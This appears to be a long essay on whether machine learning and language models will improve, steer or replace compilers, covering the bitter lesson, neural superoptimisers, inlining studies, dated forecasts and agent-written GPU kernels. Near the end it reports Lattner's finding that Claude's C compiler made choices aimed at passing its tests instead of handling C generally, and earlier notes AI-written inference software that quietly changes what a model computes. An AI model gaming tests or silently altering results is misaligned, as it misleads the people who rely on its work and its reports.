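*Machine Learning in Compilers: Past, Present and Future* (Cummins and Leather, 2020) says that many compiler optimisations are old or poorly tuned. It attributes this to the huge range of programs, machines that keep changing, and a space of possible optimisations too large to search by hand. Around 2000, researchers first got compilers to search that space automatically, and the resulting programs were far better optimised. But the searches were slow, so researchers began training models on the results of old searches to get much of the benefit from a single prediction. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learns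 from its own search. Cummins and Leather work on learned compilers, so they aren't neutral, but LLVM's developers said much the same about the constants in their inliner.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

The historical claim comes mainly from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, who sees one pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress flattens out, and the breakthrough comes from a method that uses much more computation and much less human insight. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume their computing power is fixed will naturally rely on expertise, but a few years later others with far more computing power will outperform them without it. His examples are chess,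 Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, but his chess example involves only search. Deep Blue won by searching with a hand-written evaluation function, so its victory is weak support for learned evaluation. Better support came a year after the essay, when Stockfish adopted its small NNUE network. The essay implies that compilers will try many more alternatives before committing to one and will learn their estimates from measurements.

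Nielsen mostly accepts the long-run pattern but objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's statement of it, which could mean five years or 100 and so doesn't help a compiler team decide what to build now. Nielsen admits to having no evidence but guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten AlphaZero's method if anyone had tried it in 1997. Expert knowledge plus search was the right choice on the hardware of the time. Nielsen also points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and thinks routine use is decades off, if it ever happens. Language models now write a lot of ordinary software, so "decades" looks too long if writing the code counts, although the calculator itself still does arithmetic by conventional methods.

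Nielsen's notes quote Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Engineers can state exactly when a division by two may become a shift, but nobody has an exact formula for how long 60 instructions will take on a modern processor, because that depends on what is already in fast memory and which instructions overlap. By Rezende's test, learning is a good way to predict whether a change will make a program faster but a bad way to decide whether the change is correct, and the chess engines divided the work the same way.

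In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Drew Breunig adds that the lesson needs a clear objective and good data, and that the resulting program must be efficient enough to use. Breunig was writing about businesses that want AI agents to run their processes but can't clearly define a good result. Compilers are much closer to chess, because code size and running time can be measured and a compiler team can make its own data by compiling and running programs.

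The condition about computation is more of a problem, because compilers have to run quickly. Breunig's example is Stockfish, whose team "utterly rejected scaling laws" by choosing such a small network. That is true of the network that runs during a game but misleading about training, which takes an enormous amount of computation and now uses positions scored by Leela's large network. A compiler team could likewise spend months of computer time compiling and measuring programs, then ship a model small enough to run in microseconds.

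The winning chess programs were hybrids of learned and hand-written code, but this does little to weaken the argument, because the learned part replaced the hand-written evaluation, which corresponds to a compiler's cost model. The hybrids are, however, evidence against the stronger forecast that compilers will disappear, since the best chess program still contains a lot of code that people designed for chess.

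### Compilation as a one-player game

*A code superoptimizer through neural Monte-Carlo tree search* (2022) applies AlphaGo's approach to superoptimisation, the search for the best instruction sequence equivalent to a given one. It treats the search as a game, formally a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The state is the computation to be carried out together with the instructions written so far, and each action adds one instruction. The reward depends on how fast or how short the finished code is, provided it computes the right thing.

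To compute a × b + c × d, the player can write two multiplications and an addition, or it can write one multiplication followed by a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The second version takes two instructions instead of three. An ordinary compiler finds it only if someone has given it a rule for fusing operations. The compiler also chooses registers and the order of instructions in separate steps, which can interfere with each other. In the game, the player makes all of these choices by picking the next instruction, so a player who looks far enough ahead handles the trade-offs together. Whoever writes the rules still has to decide whether both versions count as correct, because a fused multiply-add rounds its result once instead of twice and the answers can therefore differ in the last digit.

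The number of possible programs grows very quickly with length. With 50 plausible choices at each step, counting different registers separately, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ programs of 15 instructions. The 2022 system therefore uses neural networks to guide a distributed Monte Carlo tree search. It generated optimised assembly, the human-readable form of machine code, without a library of known optimisations. The paper's abstract doesn't include a figure for how much faster the code was than a compiler's.

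A precursor, *Neural Program Synthesis By Self-Learning* (2019), describes AutoAssemblet, a similar system for a different kind of task. It had to find instructions that would produce a given change in the processor's registers and memory. A policy network narrowed the choice of instructions, and a value network meant the search didn't have to follow every sequence to the end. If two registers start at 3 and 5 and should end at 8 and 5, a single instruction that adds the second register to the first is enough. But adding the constant 5 to the first register also works, so one example doesn't determine which program is wanted, whereas the rules of chess define a win unambiguously.

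The programs in this kind of work were tiny. *SuperCoder* (2025) reports that the code in earlier superoptimisers' datasets was at most 15 lines long. The function in the inlining example had 60 instructions, and with 50 choices for each instruction there are about 10¹⁰² programs of that length. People took AlphaGo's method seriously because it beat the existing Go programs almost every time. The equivalent for compilers would be beating LLVM and GCC, the other main open-source compiler, across ordinary software, and results on 15-line programs are a long way from that.

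Learning from scratch is also harder in compilation than in Go. Every game of Go has a winner, even one between two random players, so AlphaGo Zero could learn something from its first games. A random string of instructions almost never computes the right answer, and the chance falls as the program gets longer, so a learner that starts with random programs gets very little information about how to improve.

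### How much compilers miss

A learned evaluation can improve on a hand-written one only by as much as the hand-written one falls short of the best possible result. For inlining, Theodoridis, Grosser and Su (2022) measured that shortfall directly in *Understanding and Exploiting Optimal Function Inlining*. They searched exhaustively for the best inlining decisions in 1,135 source files from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs, and compared the smallest possible compiled code with what LLVM produced. They used size because, unlike run time, it doesn't depend on the input.

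Although 100 calls give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, an exhaustive search became feasible because a call that isn't inlined separates the functions on either side of it. Suppose a file has two groups of functions with ten calls each, linked only by a 21st call. If the compiler doesn't inline that call, decisions in one group can't affect the size of the other, so the search can solve each group separately. That takes 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 trials instead of 2²⁰, which is about a million. If the compiler inlines the linking call, the groups merge, and the search looks for another call to split on. Repeating this cut the search space from 2³⁴⁹ combinations to 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

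LLVM's decisions were well short of the best in many files. The search is still too slow for big files, so Theodoridis and colleagues also built a simple tuner. It flips one inlining decision at a time, recompiles, and keeps the changes that make the code smaller. On the SPEC programs its output was 7% smaller than LLVM's on average and up to 28% smaller. On LLVM's own source code it saved 15%, and on the database SQLite 10%. This is good evidence that the hand-written rule misses something, but it supports search more than learning, because the tuner has no neural network. The results also measure only code size, not speed, which is the main reason most programmers turn on inlining.

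Sorav Bansal, who led a reading group on the paper, listed its improvements of 1–15% on a slide headed "Why bother?" alongside Proebsting's law. Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, proposed the law in 1998 as a pessimistic counterpart to Moore's law. It holds that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He based this rough estimate on two approximate figures: a good compiler's optimisations made typical programs about four times faster, and people had been working on such optimisations for about 36 years. That is two doublings, or roughly 4% a year, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year.

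In recent decades, compilers may have improved even more slowly than Proebsting's Law predicts. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) compares LLVM 2.7 (April 2010) with LLVM 11 (October 2020). The law's doubling every 18 years would give a speed-up of about 1.5× over those 10.5 years. The newer version's code ran only about 10–20% faster, and optimised builds took about twice as long to compile. At that rate, doubling the speed would take between 40 and 76 years. The test used a small amount of code, so the exact figure doesn't mean much.

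Results since then have been uneven as well. *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a post on LLVM's developer forum, reports SPEC run times for versions 8 to 20 of Clang. In one comparison of eight benchmarks, Clang 20 produced the fastest code for four, and an older version was faster by 0.2% to 4.7% on the others. One of those was a chess engine, which took 402 seconds when built with Clang 20 and 384 with Clang 12. In a comparison that stopped at Clang 18, that version was never the fastest at -O3.

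Both sides can use these numbers. Compilers may be improving slowly because there isn't much left to find, or because hand-tuning has reached the plateau that Sutton describes, in which case a different method could bring further gains. The pace of past progress can't settle this, because it reflects only what engineers achieved. The inlining study is more informative because it measures the gap between what compilers achieve and what is possible, though only for inlining decisions and code size.

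People who write machine code by hand report much bigger gaps. *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?*, a forum post, argues that it is often easy to find places where the compiler has done badly, and that fixing them can make a particular program ten or more times faster on particular hardware. Its example, which it describes as slightly contrived, uses a hash table, a structure that scatters entries around a large array so that they can be looked up quickly. The program puts 5 million entries into a table with 10 million slots, then adds up the values by looking up each key in turn. GCC's code does those lookups as written, jumping around in memory. The hand-written version was about 14 times faster. It runs straight through the array and adds up every slot, which gives the same total because the empty slots contain zero.

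But the compiler wasn't allowed to make this change, because adding decimal numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. The programmer also knew that the empty slots held zeros and that the program needed every value, information the compiler lacked. A commenter added that the change doesn't require assembly, because a programmer can write the same loop in C. So a better cost model wouldn't have found any of that 14×. A model that reads the source code and works out what the sum is for might find it, but that supports models that write programs more than it supports learned heuristics.

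The post also gives a sensible explanation for why so few people collect these speed-ups. Mixing hand-written assembly with compiler output is a nuisance to maintain, and a fix to the compiler's output disappears at the next build. Other commenters said that most code spends its time waiting for networks and databases, so its speed hardly matters. Both points suggest that people leave much of the available improvement alone because it takes more effort than it's worth, not necessarily because it is hard to find. Inexpensive automated search would make more of it worthwhile, at least for code that runs often.

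### Forecasts with dates on them

Sutton gave no date for the bitter lesson, so no particular year can prove it wrong, but Elon Musk has made a dated prediction. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), he made it at a staff meeting of his AI company, xAI, on 11 February 2026, and then made the meeting public on X. The transcript in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026) confirms the wording. After a colleague advised engineers who write kernels or compilers to "think about whether it's still worth it", Musk said that "maybe even by the end of this year" people wouldn't bother with coding, because AI would create the binary, the finished file of machine code, directly. He said AI could make "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler".

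Musk hedged the date with "maybe" and then "probably", which retellings tend to omit. He did not hedge his claim about efficiency.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast hasn't come true. Programmers and AI coding tools still write source code, and ordinary compilers still translate it. Musk's own company, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, invested in that way of working when it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in August. According to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. The efficiency claim is harder to judge because it doesn't specify a program or compiler setting. A model that wrote one short routine better than LLVM would satisfy a loose reading, but the plain reading covers any program and any compiler, and no published result comes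 close to that.

The best objections appeared within weeks of the speech. *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error* (engrlog, 2026) compares the costs. Compiling a fairly complex C program takes a few hundred milliseconds and costs a fraction of a cent. A leading language model then cost $25 per million tokens, the word fragments that models produce, and even a modest binary might need millions of them. At two million tokens, each build would cost $50. This objection is strong for whole programs but much weaker for a short routine that runs billions of times, where $50 is negligible. It also weakens everywhere as models get cheaper.

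engrlog also quotes Glauber Costa, the founder of the database company Turso, whose argument doesn't depend on price. If an AI became better at compiling than today's compilers, Costa says, it would write a compiler and use that from then on. Leela's relationship with Stockfish is a fair precedent. Costa's point works against Musk's picture of the future without working against AI, since the new compiler could be far better than LLVM.

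Other forecasts are vaguer. The post about hand-written assembly gives a guess of "somewhere between 25 weeks and 25 years" for how long there will still be places where people write better code than language models, a range too wide to be much use for planning. On 1 September 2026, IANS (2026) reported a new prediction by Musk, who told a G20 session that AI would be "Stockfish-level good" at software at some point in 2027, meaning that no human could compete. That prediction still has a year to run. Unlike the February forecast, it compares AI with people instead of compilers. Compilers have written most machine code for decades, so a model could beat every human programmer and still lose to LLVM.

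## The case that compilation is a different kind of problem

Musk's phrase "Stockfish-level good" implies that software is a game a machine can win by playing well. Yossi Kreinin, a programmer who writes the blog yosefk, rejected the comparison between optimisation and chess long before that. His essay is undated, but he typed it on a Core 2 Duo running Windows XP, which suggests the late 2000s. He objected that a chess player has to follow the rules, while a person optimising a program can change them.

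Kreinin's rule of thumb was that a strong compiler without a strong human produces code 2 to 10 times slower than the two together. Chess once seemed similar, because a good player using a good program beat either one alone, but engines are now so far ahead that a human who overrules one will usually make the move worse. This barely weakens Kreinin's argument, because he had already allowed that a chess program might one day need no human help, but denied that a compiler could reach that point.

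### Where the compiler wins

Kreinin's example of a job for compilers is speeding up a loop that computes a[i] = b[i] × c + d. Each element needs a load, a multiplication, an addition and a store. Suppose the processor has a separate unit for each of these and every operation takes one cycle. Handling one element at a time takes four cycles per element. But while the processor stores the first result, it can also add for the second element, multiply for the third and load the fourth. After three warm-up cycles it finishes one element every cycle, so 1,000 elements take 1,003 cycles instead of 4,000.

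This technique, modulo scheduling, quickly gets difficult when the units don't match the work so neatly. Kreinin did it by hand for some time and found that he could keep track of a loop with about 10 to 15 temporary values at most. His code ran at about 95% of the speed of code from a later compiler, but it took so long to write that many optimisations didn't fit the release schedule. The rules of scheduling are fixed, and the compiler has a record of which operations depend on which, so it can reorder them without human input.

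### Where the programmer wins

SIMD instructions apply one operation to several numbers packed side by side in a register. A 128-bit register holds four 32-bit numbers or eight 16-bit numbers, so smaller numbers mean more work per instruction. Kreinin considers this expression, where a, b and c are arrays of 8-bit numbers and `>> d` shifts the result right by d bits:

`(a[i]*3 + b[i]*c[i]) >> d`

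If the 8-bit numbers run from 0 to 255, the sum in brackets can be as large as 765 + 65,025 = 65,790. That is 255 more than the largest 16-bit number, 65,535, so a compiler that knows nothing else about the data has to use 32 bits. The programmer may know that b[i] × c[i] never exceeds 20,000. Then the sum never exceeds 20,765, 16 bits are enough, and each instruction handles eight elements instead of four.

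A programmer without that knowledge can shift the two products separately and then add them, which also stays within 16 bits but changes the answer slightly. With a, b, c and d all equal to 1, the original gives 4 >> 1 = 2, while the new version gives 1 + 0 = 1. People may not notice the difference in an image filter, but a compiler can't assume it is acceptable, because compilers must preserve what the source code computes.

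Kreinin agrees that a language could let programmers tell the compiler how large the values get, but says they won't know when to do so. Only the person doing the low-level work notices that the expression has run out of bits. People also make bigger changes than this one, and Kreinin considers "the ability to change the rules once you start losing" part of the game. He had heard of a 5×5 filter cut to 4×4 to run on a signal processor, which reduces the multiplications from 25 to 16.

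The same trade-off appears in software that runs language models. One of Hugging Face's *ggml attention kernels* speeds up text generation by about 11%, partly by adding up intermediate results in 16 bits. On a test prompt, its output matched the original up to the 68th token and then continued differently, though just as coherently. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user.

But this argument is about compilers and people, and it has little bearing on whether a learned cost model can beat a hand-written one. Both a neural network that makes LLVM's inlining decisions and the formula it replaces have to preserve the program's meaning. Kreinin even thought it conceivable that strong AI would learn to use instructions that rearrange packed numbers, which the compilers of his day handled badly, though he wouldn't have bet money on it.

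### Other differences from chess

Chess has had the same rules for centuries, but chip makers keep changing the hardware that compilers target. A model trained on one processor may do poorly on the next. The KernelCraft benchmark tested this in March 2026 by having AI agents write code for new instruction sets. *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* (maderix, June 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 managed 56% of the basic operations and almost none of the larger blocks. On one task the agents' code was 2.5 times as fast as the compiler's, while human experts' code was 20 times as fast. That result is worse for the compiler than for the agents, since its hand-written rules lost to both. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a current model. New hardware hurts anything tuned for old hardware, including LLVM's thresholds. Hazy Research's *Retire the Abstractions* (2026) goes further, arguing that a prompt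 carries over to new targets better than a codebase tied to one, although this is more a prediction than a finding.

A compiler also has no opponent, so it can't produce its own training data through self-play as AlphaGo Zero did. Researchers have to collect programs or write a generator, and these programs may not resemble real software. The reward that self-play provides is easier to replace, because a learner can try to beat its own best earlier version of the same code. Avoiding self-play may even help, if Tseng and colleagues are right that it caused KataGo's blind spots.

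Run time measurements are noisy, while the result of a chess game is exact. The Stack Sentinel's *llama.cpp performance by build* (2026) compares three versions of a program for running language models, and counts a change in speed only if it is at least 10%. By that standard, five of its six workloads showed no clear difference. Many compiler improvements are far smaller than 10%. If single timings have a standard deviation of 2%, detecting a 0.5% gain at two standard errors takes 128 runs of each version.

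Noisy timings mean that learning takes more runs, but they don't make it impossible. In chess, each game has an exact result, but an engine's strength is still a statistical estimate, and Stockfish's developers played 60,000 games to test one change. Repetition doesn't help when something shifts every run the same way, such as a hot machine, so testers have to run the versions under the same conditions. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes how the company Together spent much of its effort on this problem when it built an AI system for optimising GPU code. The system runs its tests in several tiers and corrects its measurements for variation between runs.

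Programs also vary much more than chess positions. A simple chess network can represent any position with 768 binary inputs, but a program can have ten functions or a million, and its speed also depends on its input. Compilers usually avoid this problem by looking at a small piece of the program at a time. A learned policy can work from a short summary of each function call, as LLVM's inlining formula does, though any summary omits some information.

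The most important difference is that mistakes are more serious in compilation than in games. AlphaZero lost six of its 1,000 games in the second match against Stockfish without damaging its reputation. A compiler that mistranslated six programs in 1,000 would be useless, however fast the rest ran.

### Pike's three objections

Lee Pike builds on that last difference in *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (December 2025), arguing that replacing a compiler with a language model isn't feasible, now or in the long run. His first reason is reliability. GitHub reported running 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023. If a model got 99.9% of them right, GitHub would have 15 bad builds every hour. Pike wants an error rate well below one in a billion. One in a billion might not be enough, because a build can run the compiler many times. Building the small language Lua takes about 40 runs. If every GitHub job took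 that many, one run would go wrong about every ten weeks at that rate.

Pike doesn't think greater intelligence solves this. Even the smartest person you know would be a terrible compiler, he says, because people are bad at long, tedious work that has to be perfect. His second reason is the computation a model would need, an objection engrlog later raised against Musk. Lua is about 20,000 lines of C, and Pike's laptop compiles it in 35 seconds of processor time. His third reason is that a language model is a black box. When an ordinary compiler produces a bad program, an engineer can check its passes one by one to find the faulty one. With a model, there may be no better explanation than that the model produced that output.

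These are good reasons not to run a language model as the compiler on every build, but they are much weaker against other uses of learning. A small fixed network inside an ordinary compiler takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and leaves legality to the existing passes. And if a model writes an important routine once and a checker rejects the wrong attempts, it doesn't matter much that nine out of ten fail. The checker's reliability then matters most, and it depends on methods for proving that two pieces of code are equivalent. Pike himself expects models to help find new optimisations and prove them correct.

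Pike also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Deep Think to compile a "Hello World" program, and both instead offered him a script that would call an ordinary compiler. That observation is already out of date. By October 2026, Costa, Castes and colleagues were investigating in *AI as a Compiler* (2026) whether language models could replace the optimising part of the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels.

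### Too many combinations

maderix accepts that agents can write excellent GPU kernels, and argues that there are too many kernels to write. Imagine a company that runs five kinds of AI model on four kinds of chip, with three number formats and four ranges of batch size (how many requests the chip processes together). That makes

5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240

configurations, before counting different lengths of input. The best kernel for one often isn't the best for another, and someone has to test all 240 for correctness and speed and maintain them as drivers change. A fifth chip adds 60 more. A compiler, at least in the ideal case, needs only one new back end. maderix concludes that a team that builds all the machinery to manage this has built a compiler, "just a worse one".

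CloudRift's *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B* also reports that generating and benchmarking kernels can take weeks for one model on one card, and that the result doesn't carry over to another model or another card.

The argument depends on how much expert time each kernel takes. Writing 240 kernels is impractical if each takes an expert a week, but if an agent can write and test one overnight, it only requires renting enough machines. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an agentic system that automates both generation and validation, though the paper is a company's account of its own product.

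maderix's other point is about fusion, in which a compiler merges several operations into one kernel so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to slow memory and read them back. It can make a chain of operations two to five times faster, and an agent that sees only one kernel can't do it. But nothing forces anyone to show the agent only one kernel. Barber reports that Together's agents reached higher speeds with unrestricted access to the source code than with an IR, because even an extended IR couldn't express some of the optimisations.

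### Did llama.cpp give up hand-written kernels?

maderix's main evidence is llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers and is known for its hand-tuned kernels. According to the post, its developers rewrote it in April 2026. They supposedly replaced the hand-written kernels with templates that generate code for each kind of hardware, and deleted about 11,000 lines. One large model on an Apple M3 Ultra is said to have gone from 14.1 to 29.6 tokens a second. If this were true, it would be a striking case, because the project best known for hand-written kernels would have turned itself into something like a compiler and doubled its speed.

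The project's own record suggests that it is not consolidating its kernels. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2026) shows that developers were still adding and tuning kernels for one kind of hardware at a time between 6 and 13 April. One of them, pl752, wrote a faster routine in *ggml-cpu* for a single number format on x86 processors, and the project merged it. That spring, llama.cpp's *metal : optimize Metal Tensor API usage for GGML_OP_MUL_MAT* split a shared kernel for Apple's GPUs in two because sharing code had blocked some optimisations. A copy of llama.cpp's README from August still lists custom kernels for Nvidia GPUs, and *Release v1.0.0*, the November release of ggml, the library llama.cpp is built on, mentions "broad performance work across backends". Under the post about the rewrite, a reader asked whether a language model had written some of the prose.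 The rewrite remains unconfirmed and probably didn't happen as described.

Volunteers have maintained a large collection of specialised kernels in the real llama.cpp for years, so handling many combinations is possible, but bugs are common. In the week covered by the April report, users opened 89 issues, many of them crashes or garbled output on one kind of hardware. In one case, a model produced garbage from the second prompt onwards because a developer had rearranged how some data sat in memory and updated most of the kernels that read it, but missed one.

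### An optimiser that can ask

Kreinin allowed that a machine could do what a human optimiser does if it could discuss the program with the people who wanted it. He imagined it asking why a smoothing filter needs so many bits when they make the code four times slower. Someone, "perhaps another machine", would answer that the filter could drop a few, but a later step amplifies the errors. He said people would call such a machine a software developer, not a compiler, and doubted that they would want one on the team.

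They evidently did want one, since coding agents now have this kind of conversation routinely. Barber describes how agents helped move such decisions out of a compiler. Triton used to insert fused multiply-adds automatically, even though their different rounding can change the result. Neil Dhar of OpenAI told this year's Triton conference that the team had been using its coding agent, Codex, to help remove such hidden rules from the compiler. The team removed the fused multiply-add rule and wrote the instruction explicitly into its own kernels that needed it. The compiler now follows the source more literally, and whoever writes the source decides about the rounding. Other companies' kernels had also relied on the old behaviour, and Barber, who works at Meta, mentions hurried code searches when people learned that the change had already gone in.

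Kreinin's prediction that optimisation would always need a human looks wrong. An agent can notice that an expression runs out of bits, measure the real data and propose a 16-bit version. His claim that a compiler can't do this still holds, but partly by definition, because he would have called any program that could do it something else.

Even if b[i] × c[i] stays below 20,000 in every test, it may not do so next year, and somebody has to accept the risk of relying on that limit. Benchmark rules settle in advance what is allowed. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) explains that in KernelBench, where models write replacements for standard GPU operations, a kernel may use lower precision as long as its results stay within a tolerance of 0.01. Real users don't always get a say. *AMD-specific fork of llama.cpp* (devnull.land,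 2026) complains that new programs for running language models, written largely by AI, increasingly gain speed by changing what the model computes. One of them, Strata, runs models made of many sub-networks, called experts, only some of which handle each token. It favours the experts already in fast memory, even when the model would normally pick others.

This also affects what counts as beating a compiler. Suppose an agent rewrites Kreinin's expression to use 16 bits, and the loop runs twice as fast as the original source compiled with -O3. If a programmer put the same 16-bit types into the source, an ordinary compiler might well pack eight numbers into each instruction by itself, and the agent's lead would disappear. The agent would deserve credit for finding that 16 bits were enough, but it wouldn't have generated better machine code than LLVM.

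## The case that models will write and steer compilers rather than replace them

In Kreinin's example, most of the speed comes from noticing that 16 bits are enough, and an ordinary compiler can do much of the rest. People who hold the third position expect most of the work to divide in roughly this way, with language models calling compilers, tuning them and writing much of their source code, while conventional software keeps doing the translation. Many who argue for this position build compilers for a living, so they have some interest in its being true.

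### Compiler, orchestrator or author

Klaiber (2026) makes this case most clearly in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, which is about compilers that turn a neural network into fast code for a particular chip. Klaiber separates three jobs a language model might do. As the compiler, it would read the network and write the optimised code itself. As an orchestrator, it would run existing passes, searches and measuring tools, and save what it learned as hints for the next compilation. As an author, it would write kernels, as well as back ends for new chips. Klaiber expects models to work as orchestrators and authors, and thinks using a model as the compiler is very unlikely to be efficient.

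The reason is the amount of computation needed to compile token by token. An AI compiler has to decide, for example, which intermediate results go in the small, fast memory on the chip. Klaiber says a purpose-built planner does this in milliseconds, while a language model spends billions of calculations on each token and needs thousands of tokens. If the planner takes 10 milliseconds on a processor that does 10 billion operations a second, it uses 100 million operations. A model that does 100 billion operations per token and writes 5,000 tokens would need 500 trillion, or five million times as many. Klaiber compares this to converting a video, which models do by running ffmpeg, a standard conversion program, rather than by working out the new file token by token.

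Like engrlog's objection to Musk, the argument is convincing for code that a company recompiles all day and weaker for a kernel that runs on thousands of GPUs for months. It also assumes that the planner and the model would reach the same answer, but a model is worth using only if it finds a better one. Some researchers, including Costa and colleagues, are trying the first job anyway.

Klaiber's third job also makes the position less clear, because a model that writes a GPU kernel is generating code directly. Klaiber thinks this makes compiler infrastructure more important, but someone on Musk's side could count the same kernel as a defeat for the compiler. So the argument is good for predicting which software people will still be running, but poor for predicting what will write the fastest code.

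In *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, Snyder (2026) recalls being unsure in early 2025 whether to think of Anthropic's model Claude as a compiler, and now calls the idea a category error because Claude is "better than a compiler". A compiler makes decisions only at the last layer of software, between source code and binary. An agent can work on several layers at once, so it can change the plan when the code turns out to be slow. Kreinin makes the same point about humans, who can change the rules.

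### What agents need from a compiler

In a statement on 3 November 2026, which Barber quotes, the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, asked why anyone should put a compiler between agents and the hardware if agents can handle the low-level details of a GPU. They would keep the compiler, but mainly as a shared set of tools, because optimising a kernel is a search in which every attempt uses tokens and time, and agents shouldn't have to invent an IR and its tools each time they start. The developers have built checkers for memory access and for synchronisation, the coordination of threads that run at once. They have also defined their IR formally in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that verifying a kernel takes few resources.

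Checkers like these matter because some GPU bugs rarely show up in tests. If one thread reads a value before another has finished writing it, the kernel may give the right answer 999 times and the wrong one on the next. A checker that analyses which threads access which memory can report the bug even if every test passes.

In June, Apache TVM (2026) wrote that a kernel language has to choose the right boundary between programmer and machine, and that hiding the details works well for mature kernels on mature hardware. Its new language, TIRx, exposes much more of that detail, and Apache TVM's *Overview* presents it as a base for agent-written as well as expert-written kernels. According to Barber, TIRx deliberately applies no heuristic-based optimisations, so the kernel's writer, not a hand-written or learned heuristic, decides which optimisations are worthwhile. The November statement even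 allows that "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", as long as there is infrastructure to understand and verify programs.

PyTorch (2026), the project behind the library most AI researchers use to write their models, published a related proposal in July. In *PyTorch: a reference language*, Edward Z. Yang suggests keeping two versions of important code. One is plain PyTorch, which is clear but may be slow. The other is a fast version that a language model writes and people or agents then optimise. A third program, the verifier, checks that the two agree.

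Yang's main example is training, which needs a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change. PyTorch derives this automatically from the forward pass, which guarantees correct derivatives but hides most of the computation from anyone who wants to speed it up. Yang would have a model write out the backward pass in full, so that engineers can fuse and reorder its steps directly, and would keep the automatic version as the reference for correctness.

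The verifier can run both versions on the same inputs and compare every bit of the results, but this covers only the inputs someone tried. It can also turn both versions into graphs of operations and check that the graphs match. If the fast version computes a × b + c with one fused operation, its author also supplies the plain definition, and the verifier expands the fused operation before comparing the graphs. Because a fused multiply-add rounds differently, the graphs may match while the bits differ, and somebody has to choose which check counts. Capturing and comparing graphs is familiar compiler work, so Yang's scheme still uses a compiler, but to check the optimiser.

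Two groups that have built fast kernels with agents see less need for the old tools. One of them, at Hazy Research, wrote megakernels in 2025, which are very large GPU kernels that do work normally split among many small ones. The work was so complicated that the group built an abstraction layer first, and it still spent a couple of months dealing with race conditions and deadlocks. For its 2026 megakernel, the group deleted the layer and let agents work directly on the target hardware. It now expects specialised languages for programming Nvidia's GPUs to fall out of use.

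Together's agents did better with source code than with an IR, and they did worse with most forms of human help, as Sutton's argument would suggest. In Barber's summary, a hub of expert knowledge cut the speed-up by 25–31% for the same optimisation time. Strategies written by experts did worse than the bare instruction to "make this forward pass as fast as possible". With human-engineered tools for research and logging, agents spent up to 43% of their tool calls working out how the systems worked.

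But Together kept the parts that measure performance and narrow the search. Its cost model uses analytical estimates and measured performance to rank ways of dividing a network's work among GPUs, and discards the poor ones before any agent starts a resource-intensive optimisation. Barber thinks compilers are being taken apart more than they are disappearing, and is reluctant to name a winner because agents change so fast. Barber thought the aids that failed at Together looked much like the standard advice of six months earlier.

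### Claude's C Compiler

The best-known test of a model as a compiler author is a C compiler that Anthropic released in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on one codebase, at a cost of about $20,000. They wrote roughly 100,000 lines of Rust that could build the Linux kernel for three families of processor. At one stage all the agents kept hitting the same bug when compiling the kernel. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the files and Claude's compiler for only a random few, so that different agents could work on different bugs. The project thus depended on an existing compiler to find errors in the new one.

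Carlini reported that even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler's code was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off. The project mainly aimed to compile large programs correctly, though, so it is poor evidence of how fast a model-written compiler's code could be if speed were the goal.

Chris Lattner, who started LLVM and Clang, reviewed the design in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). His company, Modular, sells software for running AI models. He read the source and its history, and found that the first major commit had already laid out the whole architecture, which closely resembles LLVM's. Like LLVM, the compiler has an IR instruction called GetElementPtr for computing addresses and a pass called Mem2Reg that moves variables from memory into registers. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He doesn't see this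 as a fault, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

He called the result a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He also found several choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C in general, and expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. Its bug tracker appeared to confirm this.

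Lattner's explanation for this pattern is that models do well when success is easy to check, because they can keep trying until the tests pass, but no test exists for an abstraction that nobody has invented yet. Historically, he says, compilers advanced through new IRs and new ways to model optimisation. By this reasoning, he should expect a model to find a better inlining formula, because the size and speed of compiled code are measurable. His argument gives less reason to expect a model to design the next LLVM, although his evidence comes from a single project with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

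### Small rules for a large compiler

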